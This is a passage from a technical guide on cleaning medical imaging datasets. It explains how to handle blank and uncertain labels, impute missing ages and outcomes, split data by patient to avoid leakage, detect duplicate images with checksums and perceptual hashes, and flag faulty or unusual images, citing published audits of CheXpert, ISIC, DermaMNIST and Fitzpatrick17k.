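| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The middle column gives the share of visible findings that the reports did not mention, and the right-hand column gives the share of unmentioned findings that were visible. Reports omitted nearly half of the enlarged hearts, but only 7% of the reports that did not mention an enlarged heart were for images that showed one, because most hearts are normal. Both shares are based on few cases (the Wilson interval for 14 of 32 is 28% to 61%), and they are biased upward because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable. If 7.2% held for all 177,211 training images with a blank for cardiomegaly,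 about 12,700 of them would show an enlarged heart, compared with 27,000 labelled positive. The true number could be higher, because Kobayashi's team searched the whole report and CheXpert's software used only the Impression.

Counting a blank label as an absent finding remains common. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) does this for CheXpert but discloses it, which at least lets readers judge the consequences.

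An alternative is to treat blanks as unlabelled. Suppose that a share α of all images has the finding. The training loss then becomes

αP + U − αQ

where P is the average loss on the images whose reports mention the finding, counted as positive, Q is the average loss on those same images if they counted as negative, and U is the average loss on all images if they all counted as negative. U is too high because some of the images are diseased, and subtracting αQ removes their part. If α is 0.1 and counting an image as negative costs 2.0 for a diseased patient and 0.1 for a healthy one, U is 0.29. Taking away 0.1 × 2.0 leaves 0.09, exactly what the healthy 90% contribute.

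The correction needs a good estimate of α, and it assumes that the mentioned cases are a random sample of all cases. Kobayashi's team tested it on models that write reports. When the team randomly deleted the finding from 10% to 30% of the positive reports, models trained the ordinary way became less sensitive, while models trained with the correction kept a sensitivity of about 0.76. For real omissions of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the correction recovered no more hidden cases than the same training without it. The team found that the enlarged hearts mentioned in reports looked measurably different from those left out. Radiologists had presumably left out the milder cases, so these labels were missing not at random.

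### What to do with uncertain labels

An uncertain label has a different origin, since the radiologist did mention the finding but without committing to it. *CheXpert* compares five ways of training on such labels:

- Ignore them. The uncertain label contributes nothing to the loss, but the image still counts for its other findings.
- Count them as negative.
- Count them as positive.
- Train a model without them, replace each one with that model's predicted probability, and train again.
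- Make "uncertain" a class of its own. The model then gives three probabilities, and at test time the developers divide the positive one by the sum of the positive and negative ones. A prediction of 0.3 positive, 0.5 uncertain and 0.2 negative becomes 0.6.

The table gives the AUROC of each on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images.

| Finding | Ignored | Negative | Positive | Model's prediction | Own class |
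|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

No method of handling uncertain labels works best for every finding, partly because of how radiologists word their reports. A radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" usually means that it is likely, so counting it as positive works. The common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation" makes both findings uncertain, but when the panel reviewed such images, it often judged atelectasis present and consolidation absent. Uncertain labels for an enlarged heart tend to come from borderline cases or from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", which fit both enlarged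 and normal hearts.

The differences are small for a test of this size. Only two were statistically significant: positive over negative for atelectasis (p = 0.03) and a separate class over ignoring for cardiomegaly (p < 0.01). Both tests compared the best of five methods with the worst, chosen after the results were known, which makes a low p-value more likely. The atelectasis result in particular could be due to chance.

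Pneumonia was not among the five findings, and only eight images in the validation set show it. This is unfortunate because CheXpert has 18,770 uncertain images for pneumonia and only 6,039 positive ones. Counting the uncertain images as positive gives a prevalence of 11.1%, compared with 2.7% if they are counted as negative.

"Ignoring" uncertain labels is ambiguous too. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes it as leaving out every record with any uncertain finding, but the CheXpert team left out only the uncertain entries. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* uses both approaches. Its image list omits 39,323 training X-rays (17.6%) because one of five findings was uncertain, while uncertain atelectasis and effusion labels are left out only for that finding. Leaving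 out whole records can remove an X-ray with an obviously enlarged heart because its report was vague about pneumonia.

The choice also depends on who wrote the reports. According to *CLEAR*, cautious radiologists may choose "uncertain" even when the evidence suggests that the finding is present. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) studies edema partly because two labelling programs disagreed about it more than about other findings. It adds the option of splitting the uncertain labels evenly between positive and negative, which is defensible only if about half of them really are positive.

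Developers can estimate what share of uncertain findings are truly positive. Suppose radiologists read 100 of the 300 uncertain X-rays removed from hospital A's data and find pneumonia in 40. Labeling all 300 as positive would then create about 180 wrong labels, and labeling them all as negative would create about 120. A label of 0.4 for each unread image, the estimated probability of pneumonia, would be better for training. Rafferty and Rajan recommend that datasets keep uncertain findings marked as uncertain. They point out that ChestX-ray14 often recorded such findings as yes or no, so its users cannot choose how to treat them.

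### Filling in a missing age

If a model takes only the X-ray as input, its developers can keep images that have no recorded patient age. The missing ages only limit their check of how the model performs at different ages. Filling in missing ages becomes relevant when the model also takes age as an input.

Dropping incomplete cases is the simplest remedy but often the worst. In the example collection, dropping the 1,500 images with no recorded age would remove 60% of hospital B's images and none of hospital A's.

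| | Images | Labelled pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Without missing ages, if absence is unrelated to diagnosis within B | 8,500 | 640 | 7.5% |
| Without missing ages, if 75% of B's pneumonia images lack one | 8,500 | 550 | 6.5% |

Hospital B's share of the pneumonia images falls from 60% to 38% in the middle row. The patients are the same, but a model trained on the remaining images has fewer pneumonia cases to learn from, mostly from one hospital, and testing on those images would give a lower PPV.

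Mean filling replaces each missing age with the average of the known ages. Suppose the known ages average 50 at hospital A and 70 at hospital B. The overall average is 52, so 1,500 of B's images would get an age 18 years too low for a typical patient there. Using B's own average avoids that error but records 60% of its patients as exactly 70. If B's known ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, filling reduces the standard deviation to about 9.5. *A comprehensive explainable AI approach for enhancing transparency and interpretability* fills 201 missing values of body mass index in a public stroke table with the median, which is less affected by extreme values than the mean but also reduces the spread.

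A missing-value indicator is an extra column with 1 where the value is absent and 0 where it is present. It lets the model learn that a filled-in age of 70 is less informative than a recorded one. In the example collection, however, every image with a 1 comes from hospital B, and 24% of those images are labelled pneumonia, against 7.5% of the rest. The model would therefore learn to raise the pneumonia score when age is missing, which helps on this test set but does harm at a clinic where ages are missing for administrative reasons.

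Multiple imputation by chained equations uses the other variables to make a range of plausible guesses. If age, weight and smoking status all have gaps, it works like this:

1. Fill every gap with a temporary value, such as the mean.
2. Make the missing ages blank again. On the rows with a known age, fit a regression that predicts age from all the other variables.
3. Fill each missing age with a random draw around its predicted value, wide enough to reflect how uncertain the prediction is.
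4. Do the same for weight, using the new ages, and then for smoking status.
5. Repeat the cycle, often about ten times, until the filled-in values settle down.
6. Run the whole procedure again with new random draws to get, say, 20 completed datasets. Fit the model on each and average the results.

The spread between the completed datasets measures how much the gaps matter. For an estimate such as the effect of age on pneumonia, with m completed datasets, the total variance is

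T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average variance within a dataset and B is the variance of the estimates between datasets. Mean filling has no equivalent of B, so its results look more certain than they are. The method assumes that the values are missing at random, and it will not recover ages that somebody deleted for being high.

Researchers developed multiple imputation to estimate effects, not to diagnose patients. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* for filling each missing value with a single prediction from a fixed rule. Such a rule is easy to apply to a new patient, whereas standard multiple imputation needs the original patients' data every time someone uses the model.

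Mi and colleagues cite a proof that the outcome must be used when gaps are filled with random draws, but not when they are filled with fixed predictions. If hospital B's patients with pneumonia average 74 years and the others 68, a fixed rule based on hospital and label would fill all 1,500 missing ages with exactly 74 or 68, and the model could infer the diagnosis from the age. The rule also could not be applied to a new patient, whose diagnosis is not yet known. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* includes the outcome and fills each gap only once, which according to the proof is sound only if the values are random draws.

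Developers must fit any imputation method on the training data alone. They first split the patients, then compute the mean or fit the regression on the training patients, and apply the result unchanged to the test patients. Fitting it on all patients lets the test patients influence the training data, which is a form of data leakage. The effect is tiny for a mean over thousands of patients, but it is larger with small datasets and with flexible methods that copy values from similar patients. Mi and colleagues consider splitting before imputing the only acceptable order. When developers resample the data many times, they must fit the imputation again in every round.

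The fitted rule must then be deployed with the model in the clinic. *missForestPredict* notes that a measuring device may fail to record or send a value when the doctor needs a prediction. If the developers dropped every incomplete case, the model cannot make a prediction for that patient.

### Why a missing diagnosis is different

The same software can fill in a missing diagnosis, but developers should record the result as a prediction. If they store it as an ordinary label, the diagnostic model trains on another model's predictions, and a test on such labels measures how well the two models agree.

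Hinson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Identify Emergency Department Patients*, tested four ways of handling missing outcomes when predicting kidney injury within 72 hours. Only 34.5% of the 1.1 million emergency visits they studied had a repeat blood test that could show the injury. They used patient records rather than images, but the problem is the same.

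| Missing outcomes in training | AUROC | Mean predicted risk, retested | Mean predicted risk, not retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.82 | 5.24% | 2.42% |
| Assumed negative | 0.80 | 3.36% | 0.88% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.82 | 5.20% | 2.40% |
| Weighting | 0.81 | 5.04% | 2.13% |

Among the retested visits in this comparison, 4,410 of 81,231 patients (5.4%) had a new or worsening kidney injury. Assuming that patients without a test were healthy made the model predict a rate of little more than 3%. AUROC barely changed because the model still ranked patients in nearly the right order, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed the error. Counting blank labels as negative could mislead an imaging team in the same way.

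The last method in the table, inverse probability weighting, gives a patient with a known outcome more weight if similar patients seldom have one. If only a quarter of such patients get the test, each tested patient counts four times. The expert audit of the example collection did the same when it scaled up 200 positive and 200 negative images to their groups. Weighting works only if the recorded variables explain who gets the test, and it can't correct for types of patients who never get one. Hinson's team preferred it because it was the simplest method that dealt with the gaps explicitly, though dropping the incomplete cases did nearly as well on their data. For patients without a test, weighting came closest to the reference figure of 2.05%, which was itself an estimate based on rates of chronic kidney disease.

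Hinson and colleagues also checked how much their conclusions depended on the missing-at-random assumption. They recalculated the AUROCs assuming that patients with kidney injury were more likely, or less likely, to get a second test than their records would suggest. The AUROCs changed, but the methods' relative performance stayed much the same. The researchers evaluated all four models in the same way, using only visits with a real outcome.

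That restriction makes sense for images too. Predicted labels can go into the training set, preferably as probabilities such as 0.7 instead of a plain yes, with a column that marks them as predicted. The test set should contain only diagnoses that someone established.

### Missing views and scans

A poor guess at a missing age usually does limited damage, but a diagnosis depends heavily on the scans themselves. Software can now generate a plausible side view from a front view, using only that front view and data from other patients. If fluid behind the lung is invisible from the front, the generated side view cannot reveal it and may show a clear lung where a real one would have shown disease.

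Missing side views are common in chest X-ray collections. CheXpert's training set has 223,414 images from 187,641 studies, so at least four in five studies have only one image. The CheXpert team scored each view separately and took the highest score. This avoids having to fill in missing views, but it gives patients with more views more chances of a false alarm. If each view has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a healthy patient and the errors are independent, a healthy patient with two views has a 19% chance. Developers should therefore compare the false alarm rates for patients with one view and patients with several.

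To find missing scans, developers look for rows without an image and images without a row, then for incomplete examinations. Nikolov and colleagues describe the usual folder order, from patient to examination to series to individual files, which makes a missing series visible. A CT scan of the liver may include several series, taken before and after an injection of contrast dye, and a copy with only one series lacks the comparison a radiologist would use. Files within a series have instance numbers. If a chest scan with slices 1.25 millimetres apart jumps from slice 90 to slice 101, more than a centimetre of lung is missing, enough to hide a small tumour. Some programs close such gaps without a warning, so developers need to check the numbering before converting the files. To detect files that changed in transit, Nikolov and colleagues recommend comparing checksums, short codes calculated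 from a file's contents.

Incomplete examinations are best left out of tests that require every part, and developers should record how many they excluded, by hospital and diagnosis. Patients who are entirely missing have no row or folder, so developers can find them only by comparing the dataset with the original release.

### Records with too few gaps

Clinical records normally have missing values. In the Hong Kong diabetes data, 14 of 21 variables had missing values, and in a second group, of patients with high blood pressure, the share missing ranged from 1.5% to 26%. *Overcoming Missing Data*, a review of models that predict heart disease in people with diabetes, found that 40 of 51 studies reported missing data. If ten variables each lack 5% of their values, independently, only about 60% of patients have a complete row (0.95¹⁰).

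A table of thousands of patients with almost no missing values needs an explanation. Gibson and colleagues treated this as one of the signs that the stroke and diabetes tables they examined might not describe real people. The explanation can also be innocent. The Hong Kong researchers selected 50,000 patients with no missing values so that they could remove some values and test methods of filling the gaps. Someone may also have filled the gaps before publishing the table. The uploader of Kaggle's *Brain Stroke Prediction Dataset* describes using regression to predict 210 missing values in a single column, and a user who downloads only the table would see 210 estimates that look like measurements. Many identical values, or values with more decimal places than the rest, can be signs of such filling.

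Complete records are a weaker warning sign in image datasets. Hospital systems usually copy age and sex into the image header automatically, so hospital A's complete ages are no cause for suspicion. Somebody has to ask about smoking status, symptoms and weight and type in the answers, so if a dataset has all of these for every patient, it is worth asking its makers why.

Complete labels are also worth checking. Software that reads reports leaves some labels blank and marks others uncertain, yet the example collection's pneumonia column contains only yes and no. Whoever removed hospital A's uncertain images probably also changed its blanks to negatives. The original label file would show for which of A's 7,100 negatives a radiologist had ruled out pneumonia and for which the report never mentioned it. The developers could then draw a separate audit sample from the images whose reports don't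 mention pneumonia, where missed cases are most likely.

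## Finding duplicates and keeping patients apart

A dataset can also contain duplicate copies of an X-ray, or several X-rays of one patient that a program treats as separate cases. Within the training set this does limited harm, because it only gives some patients more weight than others. It does much more harm when the training set contains a copy of a test image, or another image of a patient in the test set. This is called data leakage, and it makes the measured accuracy too high.

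### How one patient lands in both sets

Suppose a developer splits a dataset at random, image by image, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. If a test image comes from a patient with three X-rays, each of the other two has a 20% chance of also being in the test set, so the chance that both are is 0.2², or 4%. The training set therefore has a 96% chance of containing another image of the same patient. For a patient with k images, the chance is 1 − 0.2ᵏ⁻¹.

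The example collection has 10,000 images from 4,000 patients. If equal numbers of patients had one, two, three and four images, the chances would be:

| Images per patient | Patients | Images | Chance that a test image has a sibling in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 96% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 99.2% |
| All | 4,000 | 10,000 | 84% |

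About 1,690 of the 2,000 test images would show a patient the model had trained on. A large network can memorise a patient's pacemaker or curved spine together with the label. If it finds 70% of pneumonia cases in new patients and 90% in patients it has trained on, its sensitivity on the test set would be 87%, but only 70% at the next hospital.

Memorising a patient helps a model only if the patient's other images have the same label. If a patient's pneumonia has cleared by the second X-ray, memorising the first misleads the model. Leakage should therefore inflate test scores most for conditions that stay the same from image to image, such as tumour type or Alzheimer's disease.

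### Splitting by patient

The remedy is to assign patients to the training and test sets and let their images follow.

1. Combine the hospital's name and the patient identifier into one key, since both hospitals may have a patient 1023.
2. Shuffle the keys and assign 80% to training and the rest to testing. To keep the two sets alike, do this separately for each hospital, and within it for patients with and without an image labelled pneumonia.
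3. Move every image to the set of its patient.
4. Check that no key appears in both sets.

The validation set also needs to be separated by patient. In eye datasets, images of a patient's two eyes have to stay in the same split. In collections of tissue slides, all patches from all of a patient's slides do too.

A split by patient still leaves about 2,000 test images from 800 people, which carry less information than images of 2,000 different people. Confidence intervals that ignore this are too narrow. The usual solution is to draw patients at random with replacement, keeping all of each patient's images, then recalculate the score and repeat this a few thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

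### How much leakage adds to the score

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour, to measure the effect of patient overlap between training and test data. They divided the slices into five parts and tested four networks on each part in turn after training them on the remaining parts. They compared keeping each patient's slices in a single part with assigning slices individually, spreading each tumour type evenly across the parts. All four networks had higher balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for the three tumour types, when slices were assigned individually.

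| Network | Split by patient | Split by image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% |

ResNet50's error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%, so a gain of three to five points is substantial. No two images in the dataset were identical, so removing duplicates would have changed nothing.

Li and Oluwadare then tried to isolate the cause. They kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices, with the same tumour types, from other people. The estimates all favoured adding slices from the test patients, but only one of the five planned tests was statistically significant. The experiment also could not show whether any benefit came from recognising the patient or from similar anatomy or scanner settings. A developer can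 keep each patient's slices in one split without knowing the cause, because the patients who come to a clinic will have no slices in the training data.

Other researchers have found much larger effects. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment by Yağış and colleagues on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, in which randomly splitting brain MRI slices inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets. It also cites a review which found that more than half of the studies detecting Alzheimer's disease on MRI may have had leakage. For tissue slides, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites inflation of up to 41 percentage points when patches from one patient were in both sets.

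The difficulty of the task probably explains much of the difference. A tumour is easy to see on most of Li and Oluwadare's slices, so a network does well even on patients it was not trained on. Early Alzheimer's disease is barely visible on a single slice, so the easiest way for a network to get the label right is to recognise the patient.

### Checksums and perceptual hashes

Copies of the same image can have different file names and patient identifiers, so splitting the data by patient can still put copies in both the training and test sets. The simplest way to find them is to compare checksums, the short codes that also reveal damaged files. Two files with the same checksum are, for practical purposes, identical. But copies can have different checksums, because the code changes if someone edits one header field or saves the picture again with different compression. Li and Oluwadare avoided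 part of this problem by calculating the checksum from the pixel values alone.

A perceptual hash is a code that stays the same, or nearly so, when the picture still looks the same. Kirchhoff and colleagues used one to search their 1,034 public datasets of three-dimensional scans:

1. Shrink the scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells, whatever its original size, which gives 4,096 brightness values.
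2. Find the median of these values.
3. Write 1 for every cell brighter than the median and 0 for every other cell. The 4,096 digits are the hash.
4. Count the positions at which two hashes differ (the Hamming distance), and flag the pair as duplicates if there are at most 100.

For example, a picture with four cells of brightness 10, 40, 60 and 90 has a median of 50 and a hash of 0011. Adding 20 to every cell moves the median to 70 but leaves the hash unchanged. Clipping every value above 70 to 70 also leaves the hash unchanged. But the mirror image, with values 90, 60, 40 and 10, has the hash 1100, which differs at every position.

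The collection's 564,885 scans make about 160 billion pairs. Instead of comparing them all, Kirchhoff and colleagues used an index that quickly finds the hashes most similar to a given one. They checked the index against a full search for 50,000 scans. The full search found a match in another dataset within the limit of 100 for 5,552 scans, and the index found the closest match for 5,539 of those.

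### What the search found and what it missed

Removing the extra copies in the 118,487 duplicate pairs would shrink the collection by 7.2%, to 524,250 scans. To count the affected datasets, Kirchhoff's team treated the 782 from OpenNeuro, a repository for brain scans, as one, which left 253. Of these, 136 overlapped with at least one other, and 107 belonged to a single connected network. So the extra copies are a small share of the scans, but a developer who picks two public datasets of CT or MRI scans has a real chance of picking related ones.

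The team found only 56,051 of the pairs with the standard hash search. They found the other 62,436 by adapting the search to particular datasets (for example, by clipping the brightness first) and by tracing overlaps by hand. To test the standard search, they looked at 5,000 scans, each paired with its closest match.

| | Really duplicates | Not duplicates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (distance below 100) | 989 | 11 | 1,000 |
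| Not flagged (distance above 100) | 974 | 3,026 | 4,000 |

A flagged pair is almost certainly a duplicate, but an unflagged pair may well be one too. The 24% in the second row applies only to closest matches, and two scans picked at random would hardly ever be duplicates. The reviewers' duplicates also include scans of one patient before and after an injection of contrast dye, and two images computed from the same CT scan with different settings. These are not exact copies, but they leak information between training and test sets just as copies do.

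Many of the other missed duplicates were scans that somebody had cropped or clipped. The team measured the effect by altering 883 CT scans and comparing each with its original:

| Change | Still flagged as a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Clipping the brightness | 96.2% |
| Cropping two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from each side | 8.7% |
| Adding two voxels to each side | 7.8% |

The search misses more than nine in ten copies that have been cropped too slightly to notice by eye, because cropping shifts the whole grid. Flips and rotations also change the hash. But for 875 of the 883 scans, the scan's own cropped version was still closer to it than the cropped version of any other scan, so the only problem was that the limit of 100 was too strict. Developers can therefore catch more copies by checking each image's nearest match even when the distance is above the limit, though in a larger dataset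 the nearest match will more often be an unrelated scan.

For the example collection, the developers would first compare checksums of the pixel values and then hashes of the pictures. Frontal chest X-rays have much the same layout, so a coarse hash will probably flag many pairs of images from different patients, and somebody has to look at the flagged pairs before choosing a limit. If two identical X-rays have different patient identifiers, the developers should treat the identifiers as one person. They could also hash the images in the large public X-ray collections and compare the hashes with those of the images from hospital B. A match would reveal the source that the file name search missed, and the developers would not have to send any image to an outside company.

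### When there are no patient identifiers

If a dataset lacks patient identifiers, the best substitute is the original release, if it has them. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes Nickparvar, a redistributed collection of brain MRI slices that includes some of the slices Li and Oluwadare used. Matching images to the original release identified the patient for 201 of the 1,600 test images. For 192 of the 201 (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient. Whether the other 1,399 test images share patients with the training set is unknown. The original release comes divided into five parts, with each recorded patient in only one part, so using that division could have avoided the problem.

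Identifiers can be wrong as well. In that release, some differ only in a final letter, and 42 of them might belong to as few as 18 people. The dataset's author advised Li and Oluwadare to treat each as a separate person, but they could not check this against the hospital's files. When they left out the doubtful patients whose slices were in different parts, ResNet50 still scored five points higher with the split by image.

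If developers can't recover the patient identifiers, they can group images that look nearly the same and keep each group in one set. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) does this for a breast ultrasound dataset by computing a 64-digit hash of each image and matching images whose hashes differ in at most 8 digits. It found eight groups containing 17 images in total and assigned them all to the data used for fitting, so no test image had a near copy in the dataset.

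This search misses most of the repeat images of the same patient. The ultrasound set has 780 images from 600 patients, so at least 180 images show someone who already appears in another. The eight groups account for only 9 of these. The rest don't look like the patient's other images, so no search for similar images can be expected to find them.

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) guards against leakage by repeating its analysis without the test cases that most resembled any training image. If the score drops sharply, leakage is a likely reason, though the remaining cases may simply be harder. A test set from a different hospital is safer, provided that neither set contains images from the other. If none of this is possible, developers can at least disclose the problem. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* splits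 a Kaggle version of a skin dataset by image because the patients were not easy to identify, and warns that the accuracy may be too high.

### How overlap spreads through collections

Splitting each dataset by patient fails to keep patients apart when the training data come from several datasets that share patients under different identifiers. This overlap is easy to miss when datasets are built from other datasets, such as those that contain the LiTS liver scans. FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both include the scans from the earlier AutoPET dataset. A team that trained on FLARE23 and tested on DAP-Atlas would believe its test was independent, but some of the test scans would also be in the training data.

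The problem grows as collections get larger. Kirchhoff and colleagues list one from 2020 with about 1,000 images and one from 2025 with about 300,000. As collections take in more of the public datasets, fewer remain for a clean test. Developers who start from a model pretrained on public data face the same problem, since the test images may have been in that data. Kirchhoff's team has published about 526,000 of its hashes, so anyone with three-dimensional scans can calculate hashes on their own computer and upload only those for comparison. The team also proposes a standard record, called MAP, for noting known overlaps.

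### Overlap among the ISIC challenge sets

The organisers of the ISIC skin image competitions released a new training set each year from 2016 to 2020 and reused many of the images. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) cites an audit of the lesion-outlining sets from the first three years, which found 1,940 images in at least two sets and 706 in all three. The 2016 training set has only 900 images. Hundreds of copies of the ISIC archive's images also circulate on Kaggle.

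Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, examined the diagnosis datasets from all five years. They removed 14,310 duplicates from the 71,372 combined training images, about a fifth of the total, and found that some images were in both training and test sets. They also surveyed 35 well-known papers that used ISIC images. Of these, 22 used more than one of the datasets, but only 5 mentioned removing duplicates.

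The 2020 set has 425 images that are pixel-for-pixel identical to another image, because of a clerical error when the organisers added them to the archive. According to *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, which describes that release, the organisers left the duplicates in so that the dataset would match the one used in the competition, and published a list of them. A user who reads the dataset's page can remove them in minutes. Copies of the dataset on other sites may not include the list.

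Matching the archive's image numbers is a quick way to find overlap, but it misses some. The *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset* was meant to be a test set that shared no images with the ISIC competitions. Matching image numbers found 146 overlaps, and comparing hashes found another 33 under different numbers, nearly a fifth of the total.

*An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) gives the clearest before-and-after figures. After 11,542 training images and 78 test images were removed from the 2018 to 2020 sets, the model's average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 94.1%, so its error rate nearly tripled. Some of the fall may be due to the smaller training set rather than to the removal of leakage.

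### DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k

DermaMNIST, the skin dataset in MedMNIST, consists of shrunken copies of the 10,015 images in HAM10000. HAM10000 has several photographs of some lesions, taken from different angles or at different magnifications, and its metadata show which belong together. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that DermaMNIST's makers had ignored these groupings when they split the images. Of the 7,470 lesions, 1,006 (13.5%) were in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, including 641 in both the training and test sets. To correct the split, the three researchers moved 778 of the 2,005 test images into the training set.

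They also checked HAM10000's metadata for mistakes by reviewing the 1,000 most similar pairs of images, and found 18 pairs listed as different lesions that showed the same one. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so few others are likely to remain.

Scores rose on the corrected dataset, with one small network going from 73.5% to 82.5% accuracy. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, because the new test set excludes every lesion that was also in the training set, and the new training set is 17% larger. The rise therefore does not show that the leakage was harmless. Measuring its effect would require a comparison on the same test images, with and without other images of the same lesions in the training data.

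Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two websites. Each file's name is its checksum and no two match, so a search by checksum finds no duplicates. Abhishek and colleagues used a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the lists. They found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95 (1 means identical). A reviewer confirmed 1,402 of these as duplicates, and a second reviewer agreed on nearly all. Many were the same photograph at another size, cropped or mirrored, and some showed the same patient with and without the camera flash.

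In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the images had different diagnoses. If both images show the same condition, at least one label is wrong or less exact than the other, and a model that gives the same answer for both will be marked wrong on at least one. A search for duplicates therefore also finds label errors, without a trained diagnostic model.

The researchers removed duplicates and images that did not show skin, which cut the dataset by 31% to 11,394 images. They then repeated seven tests that the dataset's makers had published, each with a different set of test images.

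| Test images | Accuracy, original dataset | Accuracy, cleaned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by a dermatologist | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| Random sample | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| All from the website Atlas Dermatologico | 27.4% | 16.6% |
| All from the website DermaAmin | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Skin tones 3 to 6 | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Skin tones 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| Skin tones 1 to 4 | 7.7% | 12.1% |

Abhishek and colleagues attribute the inflated original scores to duplicates and to the lack of a separate test set, since the makers chose their final model using the same images they reported results for. This would explain why accuracy fell in three tests, but it rose in the other four. The cleaned dataset also has fewer training images, different splits and newly chosen training settings, so the table cannot show how much the duplicates alone contributed.

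### Confirming duplicates and deciding what to do with them

A dataset the size of Fitzpatrick17k has 137 million pairs of images, too many for people to check, so a program ranks the pairs by similarity and people review the most similar first. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) stop when a reviewer has rejected 58 pairs in a row. If 5% of the pairs at that point were duplicates, the chance of seeing none in 58 would be only about 5% (0.95⁵⁸). The reviewers don't need to be dermatologists, since lay reviewers recognised near duplicates in the largest of the paper's datasets about as reliably as medical experts did.

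The team's six datasets were small and carefully made, and at most 2.8% of the images in any of them were near duplicates. After removing these and a few irrelevant images, they retested two skin cancer models trained on other data. The largest significant fall in AUROC was one point. Repeated images only in the test set make some patients count twice, which distorts a score far less than leakage can.

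When a dataset contains identical copies of an image, developers can keep one and delete the rest, because the extra copies add no information. If the copies have different labels, developers first have to settle the label from the report or by asking a specialist. Abhishek and colleagues deleted every copy in such cases, because a dermatologist could not have confirmed the diagnosis from a photograph alone. A second X-ray of the same patient does add information, so developers should keep it and put it in the same training, validation or test set as the first.

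Deleting near duplicates can also discard distinct images, a risk that grouping them avoids. *PelviNeXt* (2026) reports removing exact duplicates from 4,668 ultrasound images of ovaries, collected partly from YouTube, which left 3,471. Similar images were then linked into chains, so that if A resembled B and B resembled C, all three belonged to one chain. Keeping a single image from each chain left 225. Successive video frames would explain such a large drop, but a long chain can also connect images that have little in common. If developers instead keep all the images and put each chain entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, a mistaken link does very little harm.

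## Finding images that are faulty, irrelevant or unusual

Outliers are images or records that differ markedly from the rest of the dataset, and they come in five kinds.

| Kind | Example among chest X-rays | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt file | The lower half of the picture is missing | Download again or remove |
| Poor acquisition | The patient moved, or the picture is far too dark | Remove if a radiologist cannot read it |
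| Wrong kind of image | A knee | Remove |
| Impossible metadata | A patient aged 150 | Correct or blank the value |
| Real but rare case | A heart on the right side of the chest | Keep |

Normally, only the rare cases should stay in the dataset unchanged. Software can't identify them by itself because it can measure how unusual an image is but not determine why. Developers therefore use software to list suspect images, starting with the checks that take the least effort, and people decide what to do with each one.

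### Files, headers and pixel values

The simplest script opens every file and decodes its pixels. Nikolov and colleagues put the share of unreadable files at 0.1% to 0.5% even in well-kept archives, which would mean 10 to 50 images in the example collection. Some of these files may be intact, since certain compression formats need an extra software library. Developers should install it before they delete any files.

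Another script applies rules to the metadata. Nikolov's team gives examples of records to flag, such as a newborn with a mammogram, a scan dated after the patient's death, a chest X-ray whose description mentions a knee, and a CT slice thickness of 0 or 1,500 millimetres (about 1.5 is normal for the abdomen). The rules have to fit the way the dataset was made. MIMIC-CXR's creators moved all dates to roughly the twenty-second century, so a rule against future dates would flag every image. A rule that an X-ray can't precede the patient's birth would still work if the birth date had moved by the same amount.

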